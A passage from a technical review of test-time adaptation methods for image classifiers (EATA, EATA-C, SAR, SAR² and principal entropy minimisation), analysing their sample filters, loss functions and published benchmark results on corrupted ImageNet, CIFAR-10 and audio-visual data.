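Here $S(x)$ is the image's weight, or zero if the image fails either test. $\theta_i$ is a scale or shift parameter, $\theta_i^o$ is its value before adaptation, and $\omega_i$ measures its importance. The penalty pulls each parameter towards its original value, more strongly for more important parameters, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's overall strength. Niu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2,000 for ImageNet and 1 for CIFAR-10 so that the two parts of the loss have a similar size.

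EATA estimates importance once, before adaptation starts:

1. It collects about 2,000 unlabelled images from the original distribution.
2. The original model labels each one with its own top class.
3. For every image, a backward pass gives the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each $\theta_i$.
4. The average squared gradient is $\omega_i$.

These averages estimate the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. The approach comes from elastic weight consolidation, which stops a network from forgetting one task while it learns another. The penalty needs only 9.8 MB of extra memory for ResNet-50, and results are stable with as few as 300 images.

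When Tent adapted continually through the corruptions at severity 5, its accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell rapidly to zero after the first three corruption types. EATA's clean accuracy stayed close to that of the unadapted model. Much of this is due to the penalty, since EATA without it had much lower clean accuracy. The penalty barely raised error on corrupted images, where the average over 15 corruptions was 52.2% with it and 51.9% without.

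The penalty applies to helpful and harmful changes alike, so it limits the damage from noisy gradients without making the gradients more accurate. *RDumb++* (2026) notes that EATA's filters slow collapse but still fail when corruptions change quickly.

The need for clean images is awkward when the training data may be unavailable. Niu and colleagues suggest selecting them from the incoming data with methods that detect unfamiliar inputs. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) keeps EATA's usual entropy threshold in its comparisons but leaves out the penalty, because its test protocol provides no clean images. It still calls the method EATA, although Niu and colleagues use the name ETA for the version without the penalty.

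### Setting the threshold too low

Niu and colleagues chose the factor 0.4 after trying eight values from 0.20 to 0.55 on severe Gaussian noise. Accuracy was best between 0.4 and 0.5, and the lower end needed fewer backward passes. A much lower threshold left too few images to learn from, and a higher one let harmful images through. Choosing the factor this way required labels, which a deployed model doesn't have, but the same factor then worked on other corruptions and datasets.

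Tan and colleagues show that a strict threshold can lower EATA's accuracy. They reduced the factor to 0.1 on a vision transformer facing severe Gaussian noise, which cut the running time to 346 seconds, compared with 518 for Tent. Accuracy was 39.5%, about 11 percentage points below EATA's result with the usual threshold but still above Tent's 33.3%.

A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust as the model changes. Yi, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *POEM*, found that some images start just above the threshold and fall below it after the model has adapted, but EATA has already skipped them by then. Their method runs the model on the same batch again after each update and adapts on the images that now fall below the threshold. There are few such images, but the model's predictions for them were more confident than for those that passed at the start.

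### A filter that blocks almost every update

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, reimplemented EATA and found that it performed almost the same as replacing the batch-norm statistics without minimising entropy. They tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10-C under 75 conditions, one for each corruption type and severity. Replacing the statistics alone raised average accuracy by 12.17 percentage points, EATA by 12.25 and Tent by 13.29. Across the conditions, EATA differed from statistics-only adaptation by an average of 0.09 points.

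Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that reliability filtering can restrict adaptation this severely. They don't report how many images passed the filter and kept no record of individual entropies, so there is no direct way to check this. But their settings suggest that the cosine test restricted adaptation, rather than the entropy threshold.

They set the cosine limit to 0.05, EATA's value for ImageNet, instead of the 0.4 that Niu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. If the running average is even across the ten classes, every prediction has a cosine of at least $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ with it, far above the limit, and so fails the test. The first batch can still update the model because it has no earlier average to compare with. After that, the test probably blocks nearly everything. Only images that pass can change the average, so it would stay as the first batch left it. The tiny difference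 in accuracy is consistent with about one update in 50 batches.

The original CIFAR-10-C results support this explanation. Niu and colleagues used the same entropy threshold with the looser cosine limit, and on average 8,153 of 10,000 images passed both tests. They used a smaller network, ResNet-26, but that difference alone seems unlikely to reduce the number almost to zero. Guha Majumdar and Saha also used the ImageNet value for the Fisher penalty, 2,000 times the original CIFAR-10 setting, which would have limited any updates that did occur.

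The study is therefore weak evidence that EATA's entropy threshold is too strict, but it shows that the effect of the cosine limit depends on the number of classes. With fewer than 400 classes, no prediction can pass a limit of 0.05 if the running average of predictions is uniform across classes.

EATA and statistics-only adaptation each reduced accuracy in 7 of the 75 conditions, and Tent did so in 6. Most of these conditions were mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. At the lowest severity of the brightness corruption, statistics-only adaptation lowered accuracy by 0.79 points and Tent lowered it by 1.14. Most of the harm therefore came from replacing the statistics, which a sample filter doesn't control.

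The same limitation appears when images arrive one at a time. Niu and colleagues found that EATA without the penalty was then only 0.1% accurate on severe Gaussian noise. Using a sliding window of 64 recent images raised its accuracy to 32.4%.

### EATA-C

Filtering doesn't stop entropy minimisation from making the model overconfident. Tan and colleagues, who include several of EATA's original designers, measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On a continual stream at the highest severity, the error was 14.6% for a vision transformer adapted with EATA and 7.5% for the unadapted model. Their revised method, EATA-C (EATA with calibration), reduced the error to 5.1%.

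EATA-C keeps the entropy threshold, cosine test and Fisher penalty but drops the exponential weight. It also replaces entropy as the main loss. For each selected image, it makes a second prediction with a smaller version of the network, created by randomly skipping some layers. The new loss moves this second prediction towards a blend of itself and the full network's prediction. Gradients flow only through the smaller network, but the two share weights, so the full network changes too.

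Unlike entropy, this consistency loss is zero whenever the two networks' predictions match, however widely they spread their probability. A long tail of unlikely classes therefore affects the update only when the predictions differ.

A second, smaller loss uses entropy over all classes. EATA-C lowers the smaller network's entropy when both networks choose the same top class and raises it when they choose different ones. Two predictions with the same entropy can therefore receive opposite updates, which never happens in the original EATA.

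On the continual stream, EATA-C raised the transformer's average accuracy from EATA's 62.6% to 66.7% and ResNet-50's from 48.4% to 49.5%. The gap between the two methods grew over time in a street-scene test, where the model labels every pixel while fog, night, rain and snow repeat for ten rounds. Averaged over the four conditions, the overlap between EATA's predicted regions and the true ones rose from 56.9% in the first round to 57.5% in the fourth, then fell to 56.2% in the tenth, below the unadapted model's 56.7%. EATA-C's overlap rose from 59.8% to 62.3%.

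With the new losses, filtering the images no longer improves accuracy. When Tan and colleagues reset the transformer before each corruption, EATA-C reached 66.4% without the sample filter and 65.9% with it, although the filter still saved about a third of the backward passes. The comparison with EATA isn't exact because the learning rates differ, but it suggests that high-entropy images are harmful mainly when the loss always makes their predictions more confident.

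## SAR: removing unsure samples and flattening the loss

Niu and colleagues introduced SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation) in 2023 to prevent collapse on difficult test streams. They attributed the collapse to noisy images with large gradients. SAR removes some of these images with the same entropy threshold as EATA, which uses it for a different reason. To make the model less sensitive to the rest, SAR also moves the weights towards a flat region of the loss, where small changes to them hardly change the entropy.

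### The gradient around a collapse

The diagnosis comes from the experiment in which Tent caused a ResNet-50 with group norm to collapse under severe Gaussian noise, while the gradient jumped and then fell almost to zero. Niu and colleagues tracked the gradient norm, the Euclidean length of the gradient over all the weights that Tent updates. At severity 3, the norm stayed within a stable range and the model didn't collapse. At severity 5, the model started to collapse after about 120 batches, or roughly 7,700 of the 50,000 images.

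The fall follows from the entropy formula when predictions are near-certain. The jump is harder to interpret. Niu and colleagues take it as a sign that some images produce large gradients that disrupt adaptation. But it could also be an early symptom of collapse, because when many images push the model towards the same class, their gradients add up in the batch average instead of partly cancelling. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the norm in the same experiment as rising continually before the collapse, and concludes that the damage builds up over time.

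### Why an entropy threshold misses some large gradients

Even if large gradients are the problem, entropy is a more practical filter than gradient norm. Typical gradient norms differ between models and between corruptions, so no single cutoff would work for all of them. Entropy always lies between 0 and $\ln C$, which makes a general threshold easier to choose, and computing it doesn't require a backward pass.

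Niu and colleagues therefore plotted each image's gradient norm against its entropy and divided the plot into four areas. The table adds an invented example prediction for each area. In each example, one of a thousand classes has the probability shown, and the others share the rest evenly.

| Area | Entropy | Gradient | Example: top probability | Example: entropy | Example: length of logit gradient |
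|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | large | 0.6 | 3.44 | 1.76 |
| 2 | high | small | 0.1 | 6.54 | 0.42 |
| 3 | low | small | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 | low | large | 0.7 | 2.68 | 1.63 |

A threshold of $0.4 \ln C$, or 2.76 for a thousand classes, removes areas 1 and 2. Ideally, SAR would learn only from area 3, but the images in area 4 also pass. In predictions shaped like these examples, the logit gradient is longest at an entropy of about 3.65, and at the threshold it is still 94% of that maximum. The threshold therefore lets through many gradients that are nearly as large as the ones it blocks. (The plot shows gradients of the weights, which also depend on the image's features, so the examples are only a rough guide.)

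SAR also does without EATA's exponential weight, so the images just below the threshold dominate its updates.

### SAR, batch by batch

1. The model makes its predictions for a batch, and SAR computes the entropy of each one over all the classes.
2. SAR discards every image whose entropy is above $0.4 \ln C$.
3. A backward pass gives the gradient $g$ of the remaining images' average entropy with respect to the scales and shifts.
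4. SAR temporarily moves these weights a distance of $\rho = 0.05$ in the direction of $g$, where the entropy rises fastest.
5. A second forward and backward pass gives the gradient at the shifted weights.
6. SAR returns to the original weights and takes a descent step using the second gradient.
7. It updates a running average of the entropy, in which the newest value counts for a tenth. If the average falls below 0.2, SAR resets all the adapted weights to their values before adaptation.

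The second pass adds little time because few images go through it. On severe Gaussian noise, 12,710 of the 50,000 images passed the filter, and SAR took 115 seconds while Tent took 110.

SAR also leaves the layers nearest the output unchanged, because the model is more sensitive to changes there. It freezes the last of the four layer groups in ResNet-50 and the last three blocks of the vision transformer. Tent updates the scales and shifts in every normalisation layer, so any comparison between the two methods also reflects this difference.

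### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Steps 3 to 6 come from Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, who developed the technique for training with labels. It minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

In SAR, $L$ is the average entropy of the images that pass the filter. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so, as *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) explains, the usual approximation takes one or a few uphill steps. SAR takes one. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, $L(\theta+\epsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \epsilon^\top g$, and the worst change of length $\rho$ points along the gradient:

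$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

This change raises the loss by about $\rho\lVert g\rVert$, so the method approximately minimises $L + \rho\lVert g\rVert$. The same result appears in the gradient at the shifted weights:

$$\nabla L(\theta + \hat\epsilon) \approx g + \rho\,\frac{\nabla^2 L\; g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

The first term lowers the entropy. The second is the gradient of $\rho\lVert g\rVert$, so each step also tends to reduce the gradient's norm. This suits SAR, whose designers attribute collapse to large gradients.

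A flat region should also limit the damage from any noisy steps that remain. Suppose the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}ad^2$, where $d$ is the distance from the minimum and $a$ is the curvature. A noisy update that moves the weights 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by 0.005 if it is 1. When Foret and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature at the end of training was about 1 with their method, compared with about 24 without it.

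However, this argument applies to the entropy rather than the accuracy. A collapsed model has very low entropy and almost no gradient, so it probably sits in a flat region too. Flattening can help the model avoid collapse during adaptation, but flatness doesn't distinguish a good solution from a collapsed one. Niu and colleagues plotted the entropy around the adapted weights of a vision transformer and found a larger low-entropy area with SAR than with Tent. Their matching plot for ResNet-50 is weaker evidence about the effect of flattening, because it compares SAR after the whole test set with Tent at batch 120, just before Tent collapses.

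### Evidence from training with wrong labels

The closest independent support for the flatness argument comes from training on wrong labels. Foret and colleagues randomly changed a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels and tested the trained network on correctly labelled images. With 40% of the labels changed, accuracy was 93.4% with sharpness-aware minimisation and 68.8% with ordinary gradient descent. With 80% changed, the accuracies were 77.9% and 26.2% respectively.

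*Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) argues that SAM works largely by learning more correctly labelled examples before it fits the mislabelled ones, so flatness may not be the reason it helps. In linear models, SAM gives more weight to examples whose loss is already low. If this also happens with an entropy loss, flattening would favour confident images, much as EATA's exponential weight does. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) finds that SAM amplifies the gradients of both clean and noisy examples, but those of clean examples more, and that it slows the learning of wrong labels by reducing certain components of the gradient.

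It is also somewhat unclear which kind of sharpness the method reduces. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that it reduces sharpness in the worst direction when each step uses all the data, but average sharpness over all directions when each step uses one example. SAR falls between these two cases on a normal stream, where about 16 images per batch passed the filter under severe Gaussian noise. When images arrive one at a time, SAR matches the second case.

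Wrong labels are also an imperfect stand-in for wrong predictions. Foret and colleagues changed labels at random, which spread the errors across many classes, whereas a model under distribution shift often assigns the same wrong class to many images. Their networks also trained for 200 epochs and could memorise individual errors, while SAR sees each test image once.

### Why clipping did worse

Gradient clipping, a simpler response to large gradients, limits either each component of the gradient or its overall norm before the weights change. Niu and colleagues tried both on the vision transformer with severe shot noise and images arriving in class order. Limits of 0.001 per component or 0.1 on the norm prevented collapse, but accuracy was barely better than the unadapted model's 6.7%, whereas SAR reached 47.6%. With looser limits of 0.005 per component or 1.0 on the norm, the model collapsed.

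A low clipping limit shrinks useful gradients along with harmful ones, so the model hardly learns. Limiting each component separately also changes the gradient's direction, because it cuts the largest components most. If many images in a batch push the model towards the same wrong class, clipping only slows that shift.

These results also count against the idea that a few oversized steps cause collapse. If they did, limiting those steps should have prevented collapse without stopping useful learning. However, the evidence covers only four settings on one corruption, and a value between those tested might have worked better. SAR's filter alone reached 35.7% on the same stream, so most of SAR's advantage over clipping comes from choosing images rather than from flattening the loss.

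### What each part contributes

Niu and colleagues added SAR's components one at a time on class-ordered streams at the highest severity. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the averages cover all 15 corruptions.

| Version | ResNet-50 (group norm), average | ResNet-50, fog | ViT-Base, average | ViT-Base, shot noise | ViT-Base, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6 | 33.6 | 29.9 | 6.7 | 15.8 |
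| Entropy of every image | 24.6 | 2.6 | 47.6 | 1.9 | 10.1 |
| With the filter | 31.7 | 2.4 | 53.1 | 35.7 | 13.3 |
| With the filter and flattening | 37.0 | 49.3 | 54.5 | 47.6 | 19.7 |
| With resetting as well | 37.0 | 49.0 | 58.2 | 47.6 | 49.1 |

The filter brings ResNet-50 just above its unadapted accuracy, and flattening adds another 5.3 points. About three fifths of that gain comes from fog, because flattening prevents a collapse there that the filter alone doesn't. On most other corruptions, flattening changes accuracy by less than a point. It seems mainly to prevent collapse and to have little effect on a model that is already adapting well.

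Flattening isn't sensitive to the exact value of $\rho$ between 0.03 and 0.1. On the transformer's shot-noise stream, accuracy was between 47.2% and 47.7% for every value tested in that range, but only 40.3% at 0.01. Niu and colleagues always combined flattening with the filter, so the experiments don't show how well it would work alone.

Resetting does not improve accuracy on ResNet-50. On the transformer it adds 3.7 points, all from snow and frost, where the model had collapsed. It is a useful safeguard but does not replace the rest of SAR. Adding resetting to Tent on the same streams raised accuracy from 22.0% to 26.1% on ResNet-50 and from 47.3% to 52.3% on the transformer.

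The reset also misses some failures. SAR's accuracy on ResNet-50 was 22.5% for snow and 9.2% for elastic stretching, compared with 40.4% and 18.7% without adaptation. The running average presumably stayed above 0.2 in both cases. Unlike the filter's threshold, the 0.2 limit doesn't depend on the number of classes. An accurate model on an easy ten-class task could have an average entropy below 0.2, and SAR would then keep resetting it.

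Results on other streams are less consistent. When the transformer received one image at a time, the filter raised average accuracy only from 48.8% to 50.5%, and it lowered accuracy on Gaussian noise from 42.9% to 34.8%. Also flattening the loss raised the average to 55.7%.

The frozen layers may also explain part of SAR's gain. The ablation's baseline, which minimises the entropy of every image, is slightly better than Tent on class-ordered streams and much better with mixed corruptions, where ResNet-50 reached 33.5% with this baseline and 13.4% with Tent. The filter raised this to 38.1% and flattening to 38.2%. The paper doesn't explain the gap between the two baselines, but the frozen layers are the most likely reason. If so, they account for about four fifths of SAR's lead over Tent on the mixed stream. On the transformer, the two baselines are close, at 18.5% and 16.5%, and the filter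 raises accuracy to 55.2%. When Niu and colleagues published the ablation again in 2025, they used Tent's results as the baseline, which attributes the whole difference to the filter.

### Unlikely classes in SAR

SAR computes the entropy over all classes in both backward passes, so unlikely classes affect both the direction in which it shifts the weights and the final gradient. As in EATA, the filter limits their influence only by discarding whole images.

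Suppose an image passes SAR's filter with a top probability of 0.7. If the remaining 0.3 is spread evenly over 999 classes, the push on the top logit is about nine times as strong as it would be if a single rival class held all of it. Flattening the loss favours weights with a small overall gradient, whether that gradient comes from unlikely classes, a wrong top class or a useful correction. SAR could use a truncated entropy in both optimisation passes, but neither of its two papers tests this.

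### SAR²: watching the features

SAR² extends SAR with two losses on the features that enter the network's last layer. Niu and colleagues developed it after tracking two properties of these features while running Tent.

Redundancy measures how strongly the $D$ feature dimensions repeat one another, where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between dimensions $i$ and $j$:

$$R = \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{i \neq j} r_{ij}^2$$

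It is zero when all the dimensions are uncorrelated and $D$ when they are all perfectly correlated. Inequity measures bias towards particular classes. It takes the average of the features, $\mu$, passes it through the last layer as if it came from a single image, and compares the entropy of the resulting prediction $p'$ with the maximum:

$$I = \ln C + \sum_c p'_c \log p'_c$$

If the features treat all classes equally, their average should favour none of them, and inequity is zero.

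Redundancy and inequity were both higher under more severe corruption, even before adaptation. On ResNet-50 with severe Gaussian noise, redundancy stayed level while accuracy was still improving, then rose sharply with the collapse. Inequity accelerated from early on, so it was an earlier warning sign. In most of the eight collapses that Niu and colleagues examined, the model ended up predicting the class that its features had favoured from the start. ResNet-50 collapsed to the same class under all three types of noise. This fits a systematic bias better than random disruption by individual images, although large gradients could still speed up the collapse.

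SAR² adds both measures to SAR's loss, so that adaptation reduces them along with the entropy. If they were computed on each batch, reducing inequity could push apart features that should be similar when images arrive in class order, and a batch of one image would have no correlations to measure. SAR² therefore stores an average feature vector for each predicted class and computes the new losses on these averages. Each batch updates only the vectors of the classes predicted in it. Training with the new losses begins once about 100 classes have a stored vector.

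On class-ordered streams, SAR² raised accuracy from SAR's 37.2% to 51.7% on ResNet-50 and from 58.0% to 64.6% on the transformer. When ResNet-50 went through all 15 corruptions without a planned reset, with images still in class order, accuracy rose from 27.4% to 49.3%. Averaged over class-ordered, mixed and single-image streams, the transformer's accuracy was 57.1% with SAR, 62.8% with redundancy added, 61.1% with inequity added and 64.4% with both.

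The comparison isn't entirely like for like, since SAR² uses learning rates four to five times as high as SAR's. SAR² also took 226 seconds on severe Gaussian noise, about twice as long as SAR, because the new losses use every image. A faster version that also filters images for the new losses took 163 seconds but lost 0.4 points of accuracy on mixed corruptions.

### Improving the features without entropy

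Niu and colleagues also added the new losses to Tent, without SAR's filter or flattening. The table gives average accuracy in percent at the highest severity, with one corruption at a time and shuffled classes. Information maximisation, an older way to prevent bias, maximises the entropy of the batch's average prediction.

| Loss | ResNet-50 (group norm) | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6 | 29.9 |
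| Entropy (Tent) | 25.1 | 47.9 |
| Entropy and information maximisation | 38.2 | 53.8 |
| Entropy and inequity | 48.9 | 59.3 |
| Redundancy alone | 49.1 | 52.5 |
| Entropy and redundancy | 50.7 | 60.9 |

Inequity does better than information maximisation, probably because it averages features instead of predictions. With 64 images and a thousand classes, the average prediction can be perfectly even only if every probability is at most 0.064, so information maximisation discourages confident predictions for individual images. Inequity can be zero even when every prediction is confident.

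SAR's main loss minimises the entropy of the predictions for individual images, which lowers the probabilities of unlikely classes. SAR² also reduces inequity by maximising the entropy of the prediction for the average feature, which raises the probabilities of unlikely classes in that prediction. Both entropies cover all the classes.

The redundancy loss doesn't use class probabilities in this test, so it can't introduce noise from unlikely classes. On its own, it still did better than Tent on both networks. It helped a ResNet-50 with batch norm much less, reaching 32.9% compared with Tent's 42.6%.

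Improving the features beforehand can also prevent collapse caused by entropy minimisation. On class-ordered images with severe Gaussian noise, Tent's accuracy on ResNet-50 was 2.6%. Six steps with the two feature losses before adaptation raised it to 33.5%, close to SAR's 33.7%, even though Tent still used every image and class in its entropy loss.

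## How the methods compare on the same tests

Tent, EATA, SAR and principal entropy minimisation all lower prediction entropy, but they differ in what they leave out and what information they need. The compute figures in the table are for a ResNet-50 with group norm processing 50,000 images with severe Gaussian noise.

| Method | Leaves out | Needs | Backward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
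| Tent | nothing | good batch statistics, if the network has batch norm | 50,000 | 110 |
| EATA | unsure and repetitive samples | the same, and about 2,000 clean images | 26,196 | 114 |
| SAR | unsure samples | a network with group or layer norm | 25,420 | 115 |
| Principal entropy | low-probability classes | a value for $k$ | one per sample | not tested |

Niu and colleagues took these timings for the SAR paper. EATA is slightly slower than Tent here but was slightly faster in the EATA paper, so the small differences probably come from the implementation. All three are much faster than MEMO, which adapts to 64 altered copies of each image and took 55,980 seconds.

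Speed figures for principal entropy minimisation exist only for the full audio-visual method that includes it, ABPEM (attention bootstrapping with principal entropy minimisation). On Kinetics50-C, Zhao and colleagues measured 87 clips per second for ABPEM, 70 for EATA, 69 for Tent and 56 for SAR. ABPEM is faster even though it updates nine times as many weights as the other three, probably because those weights are near the output, in the module that combines sound and picture. Tent, EATA and SAR have to backpropagate through the encoders to reach the normalisation layers inside them. ABPEM's speed therefore comes from which weights it updates and has little to do with dropping classes.

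### One corruption at a time

EATA's standard test uses shuffled images with one corruption at a time, as Tent's did, and resets the model before each new corruption. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of a ResNet-50 with batch norm at the highest corruption severity, calculated from the error rates that Niu and colleagues report.

| Corruption group | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent | EATA |
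|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2.3 | 16.0 | 29.6 | 35.9 |
| Blur | 16.3 | 27.1 | 36.6 | 41.8 |
| Weather | 30.9 | 46.1 | 53.3 | 56.3 |
| Digital | 18.6 | 40.4 | 47.7 | 54.4 |
| All 15 corruptions | 18.0 | 33.5 | 42.6 | 47.8 |

EATA beats Tent on all 15 corruptions, by an average of 5.2 percentage points. About a quarter of that lead comes from the contrast corruption, where EATA reached 44.3% accuracy and Tent reached 25.1%. Tent's result there was barely better than updating the normalisation statistics without minimising entropy. On the brightness corruption, where most predictions are already correct, EATA leads by only 0.6 points.

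EATA's lead over Tent also depends on how many test images the model adapts to. With Gaussian noise, the lead was 1.1 points with 256 images and 6.7 points with 10,000, and it stayed about the same with all 50,000. We'd expect this if bad updates reduce accuracy mainly by accumulating. The problem remains in larger networks, since EATA led Tent by 6.5 points on a ResNet-152.

EATA's advantage over Tent is smaller on other data. On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, EATA's accuracy was 45.2% and Tent's was 42.3%. On CIFAR-10-C, EATA averaged 80.3% over all severities and Tent averaged 79.8%. EATA skipped fewer than a fifth of the CIFAR-10-C images, so its results had less opportunity to differ from Tent's.

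### Harder streams

Niu and colleagues tested SAR on streams where the images arrive in class order, with mixed corruptions, or one at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. It has no SAR results for batch norm because SAR was designed for group norm and layer norm.

| Network | Stream | Unadapted | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm | class order | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | |
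| | mixed | 18.0 | 2.3 | 26.8 | |
| | one at a time | 18.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| ResNet-50, group norm | class order | 30.6 | 22.0 | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| | mixed | 30.6 | 13.4 | 38.1 | 38.3 |
| | one at a time | 30.6 | 21.5 | 36.5 | 34.5 |
| ViT-Base, layer norm | class order | 29.9 | 47.3 | 49.9 | 58.0 |
| | mixed | 29.9 | 16.5 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| | one at a time | 29.9 | 47.7 | 46.6 | 56.3 |

With batch norm, selecting samples helps on the mixed stream but not on the other two. Misleading batch statistics affect every image in a batch, so a filter may have no reliable predictions to select. Larger batches only partly solve this problem. On the mixed stream, increasing the batch size from 64 to 1,024 raised Tent's accuracy from 2.3% to 16.4%, still below the unadapted network's 18.0%.

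With group norm or layer norm, SAR has the best average in five of the six cases, but its lead over EATA ranges from 0.2 to 9.7 points. Failures on individual corruptions strongly affect these averages. On the transformer's class-ordered stream, SAR leads by 8.1 points, and more than a third of this comes from the contrast corruption, where EATA fell from 43.9% without adaptation to 21.7%, while SAR rose to 66.2%. EATA did better than SAR on snow and frost in the same test.

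Similarly, fog and elastic stretching account for over nine tenths of EATA's 2-point lead over SAR on ResNet-50 with one image at a time. SAR was worse than the unadapted network on both. On most of the other corruptions, the two methods are within about a point of each other. SAR's results also vary between runs. With the transformer on the class-ordered stream, the standard deviation was 7.4 points for shot noise and 7.1 for snow, but only 0.5 for the average over all corruptions.

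The ranking of Tent and EATA changes under milder corruption. At severity 3, EATA was less accurate than Tent in four of the six cases with group norm or layer norm. For example, when images reached the transformer one at a time, EATA's accuracy was 63.6% and Tent's was 69.2%. SAR was more accurate than both in all six cases, though sometimes only slightly (70.7% against Tent's 70.2% on the transformer's mixed stream). Filtering out uncertain images seems to help mainly when the corruption is severe enough for Tent to collapse, and otherwise it can discard useful updates.

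### How fair the comparison with SAR is

Niu and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, on the same images in the same order, which removes one common source of error. But the methods differ in ways unrelated to sample selection, such as SAR's frozen layers and the larger steps that EATA's weights produce. When the methods processed one image at a time, SAR also had twice the learning rate of the other two.

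EATA has the advantage of 2,000 clean images, which Niu and colleagues mention when discussing its better result on ResNet-50. SAR includes resetting, which EATA lacks, but when they added resetting to EATA, its accuracy improved only marginally.

The SAR paper gives EATA's entropy threshold as $0.1 \ln 1000$, a quarter of the usual value, but this is probably a misprint. Tan and colleagues found that such a strict threshold can lower EATA's accuracy by about 11 points. In the SAR paper, however, EATA reached 26.8% on mixed corruptions with batch norm at severity 5 and 52.6% at severity 3, almost exactly the 26.6% and 52.6% that the EATA paper reports with the usual threshold.

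None of these tests includes principal entropy, so the ImageNet-C results can only compare methods that select samples with one that doesn't.

### Results with sound and picture

Zhao and colleagues compared all four methods on audio-visual clips, testing principal entropy as part of ABPEM. They corrupted either the picture or the sound at the highest severity and left the other clean. The table gives average accuracy in percent and includes READ, the earlier audio-visual method.

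| Test set | Corrupted input | Unadapted | Tent | EATA | SAR | READ | ABPEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics50-C | picture | 59.9 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Kinetics50-C | sound | 69.3 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 72.5 |
| VGGSound-C | picture | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| VGGSound-C | sound | 25.6 | 4.5 | 29.4 | 20.1 | 32.4 | 36.1 |

ABPEM has the highest accuracy in every row. Its gains are largest when the corruption affects the more informative input, which is the picture in Kinetics50-C and the sound in VGGSound-C. Tent, EATA and SAR hardly change accuracy in the first three rows. On VGGSound-C with corrupted sound, Tent makes accuracy collapse, SAR lowers it and EATA raises it.

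The gap between EATA and SAR in the last row is hard to attribute to noisy samples alone, since both methods normally use the same entropy threshold. Any of EATA's other components could explain its better result.

### Why ABPEM's lead does not isolate class truncation

ABPEM differs from Tent, EATA and SAR in much more than the classes it leaves out, because it also has the attention and class-balancing losses and updates the attention layer instead of the normalisation layers. When only one input is corrupted, a method that can shift attention to the clean one has an obvious advantage, whatever entropy loss it uses.

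READ is therefore a better comparison, since it updates the same weights and also balances the classes. On Kinetics50-C with a corrupted picture, ABPEM scores 2.5 points higher than READ, which is about half of its 5.1-point gain over the unadapted model. The attention loss could account for much of that 2.5-point difference.

READ also seems to leave out unlikely classes already. AdaPGC, a method introduced in *Multi-modal Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Probabilistic Gaussian Calibration* (2026), has a confidence loss that follows READ's. For a clip whose most likely class has probability $u$, this loss is

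$$L = -u \log u$$

This is principal entropy with $k = 1$. ABPEM's lead over READ is no evidence that a truncated entropy is better than the full one if READ's loss also has this form. Both losses would then be truncated, with READ using one class and ABPEM using eight on Kinetics50-C and 30 on VGGSound-C. The only direct evidence on that question is Zhao and colleagues' ablation on Kinetics50-C, which doesn't include a sample filter.

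### A rerun with a different ranking

Li and Feng (2025) retested all four methods in *Bridging Modalities via Progressive Re-alignment for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation*, which also introduces their own method, BriMPR. They used the same network, each paper's recommended settings and three random seeds, and added a harder test that corrupts both inputs.

| Test set | Corrupted input | Unadapted | Tent | EATA | SAR | READ | ABPEM |
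|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics50-C | picture | 60.5 | 60.1 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Kinetics50-C | sound | 69.4 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| Kinetics50-C | both | 31.8 | 28.1 | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.9 | 39.4 |
| VGGSound-C | picture | 56.2 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 56.0 | 56.7 | 52.4 |
| VGGSound-C | sound | 25.0 | 4.6 | 32.7 | 17.1 | 32.4 | 29.5 |
| VGGSound-C | both | 9.5 | 1.6 | 12.1 | 5.4 | 14.6 | 15.2 |

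On Kinetics50-C, ABPEM still beats all three methods designed for images. But when the picture is corrupted, its lead over EATA falls from 4.9 points to 2.6, and its lead over READ falls from 2.5 points to 0.7. When the sound is corrupted, it has no lead over READ.

The ranking doesn't hold on VGGSound-C. With corrupted sound, EATA beats ABPEM by 3.2 points, whereas Zhao and colleagues found ABPEM ahead by 6.7. With a corrupted picture, ABPEM is 3.8 points worse than no adaptation. ABPEM again beats EATA and READ when both inputs are corrupted, which suggests its attention loss helps most when neither input is fully reliable.

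It isn't clear why ABPEM did so much worse in the rerun. Li and Feng kept the recommended 30 classes and the same learning rate, so the cause may be the batch size or a difference in the code. Principal entropy can push probability towards the excluded classes when a prediction is uncertain, but this effect doesn't fit the results very well. It should do the most harm with corrupted sound, where accuracy is much lower, yet ABPEM gained 4.5 points there and lost accuracy with the corrupted picture.

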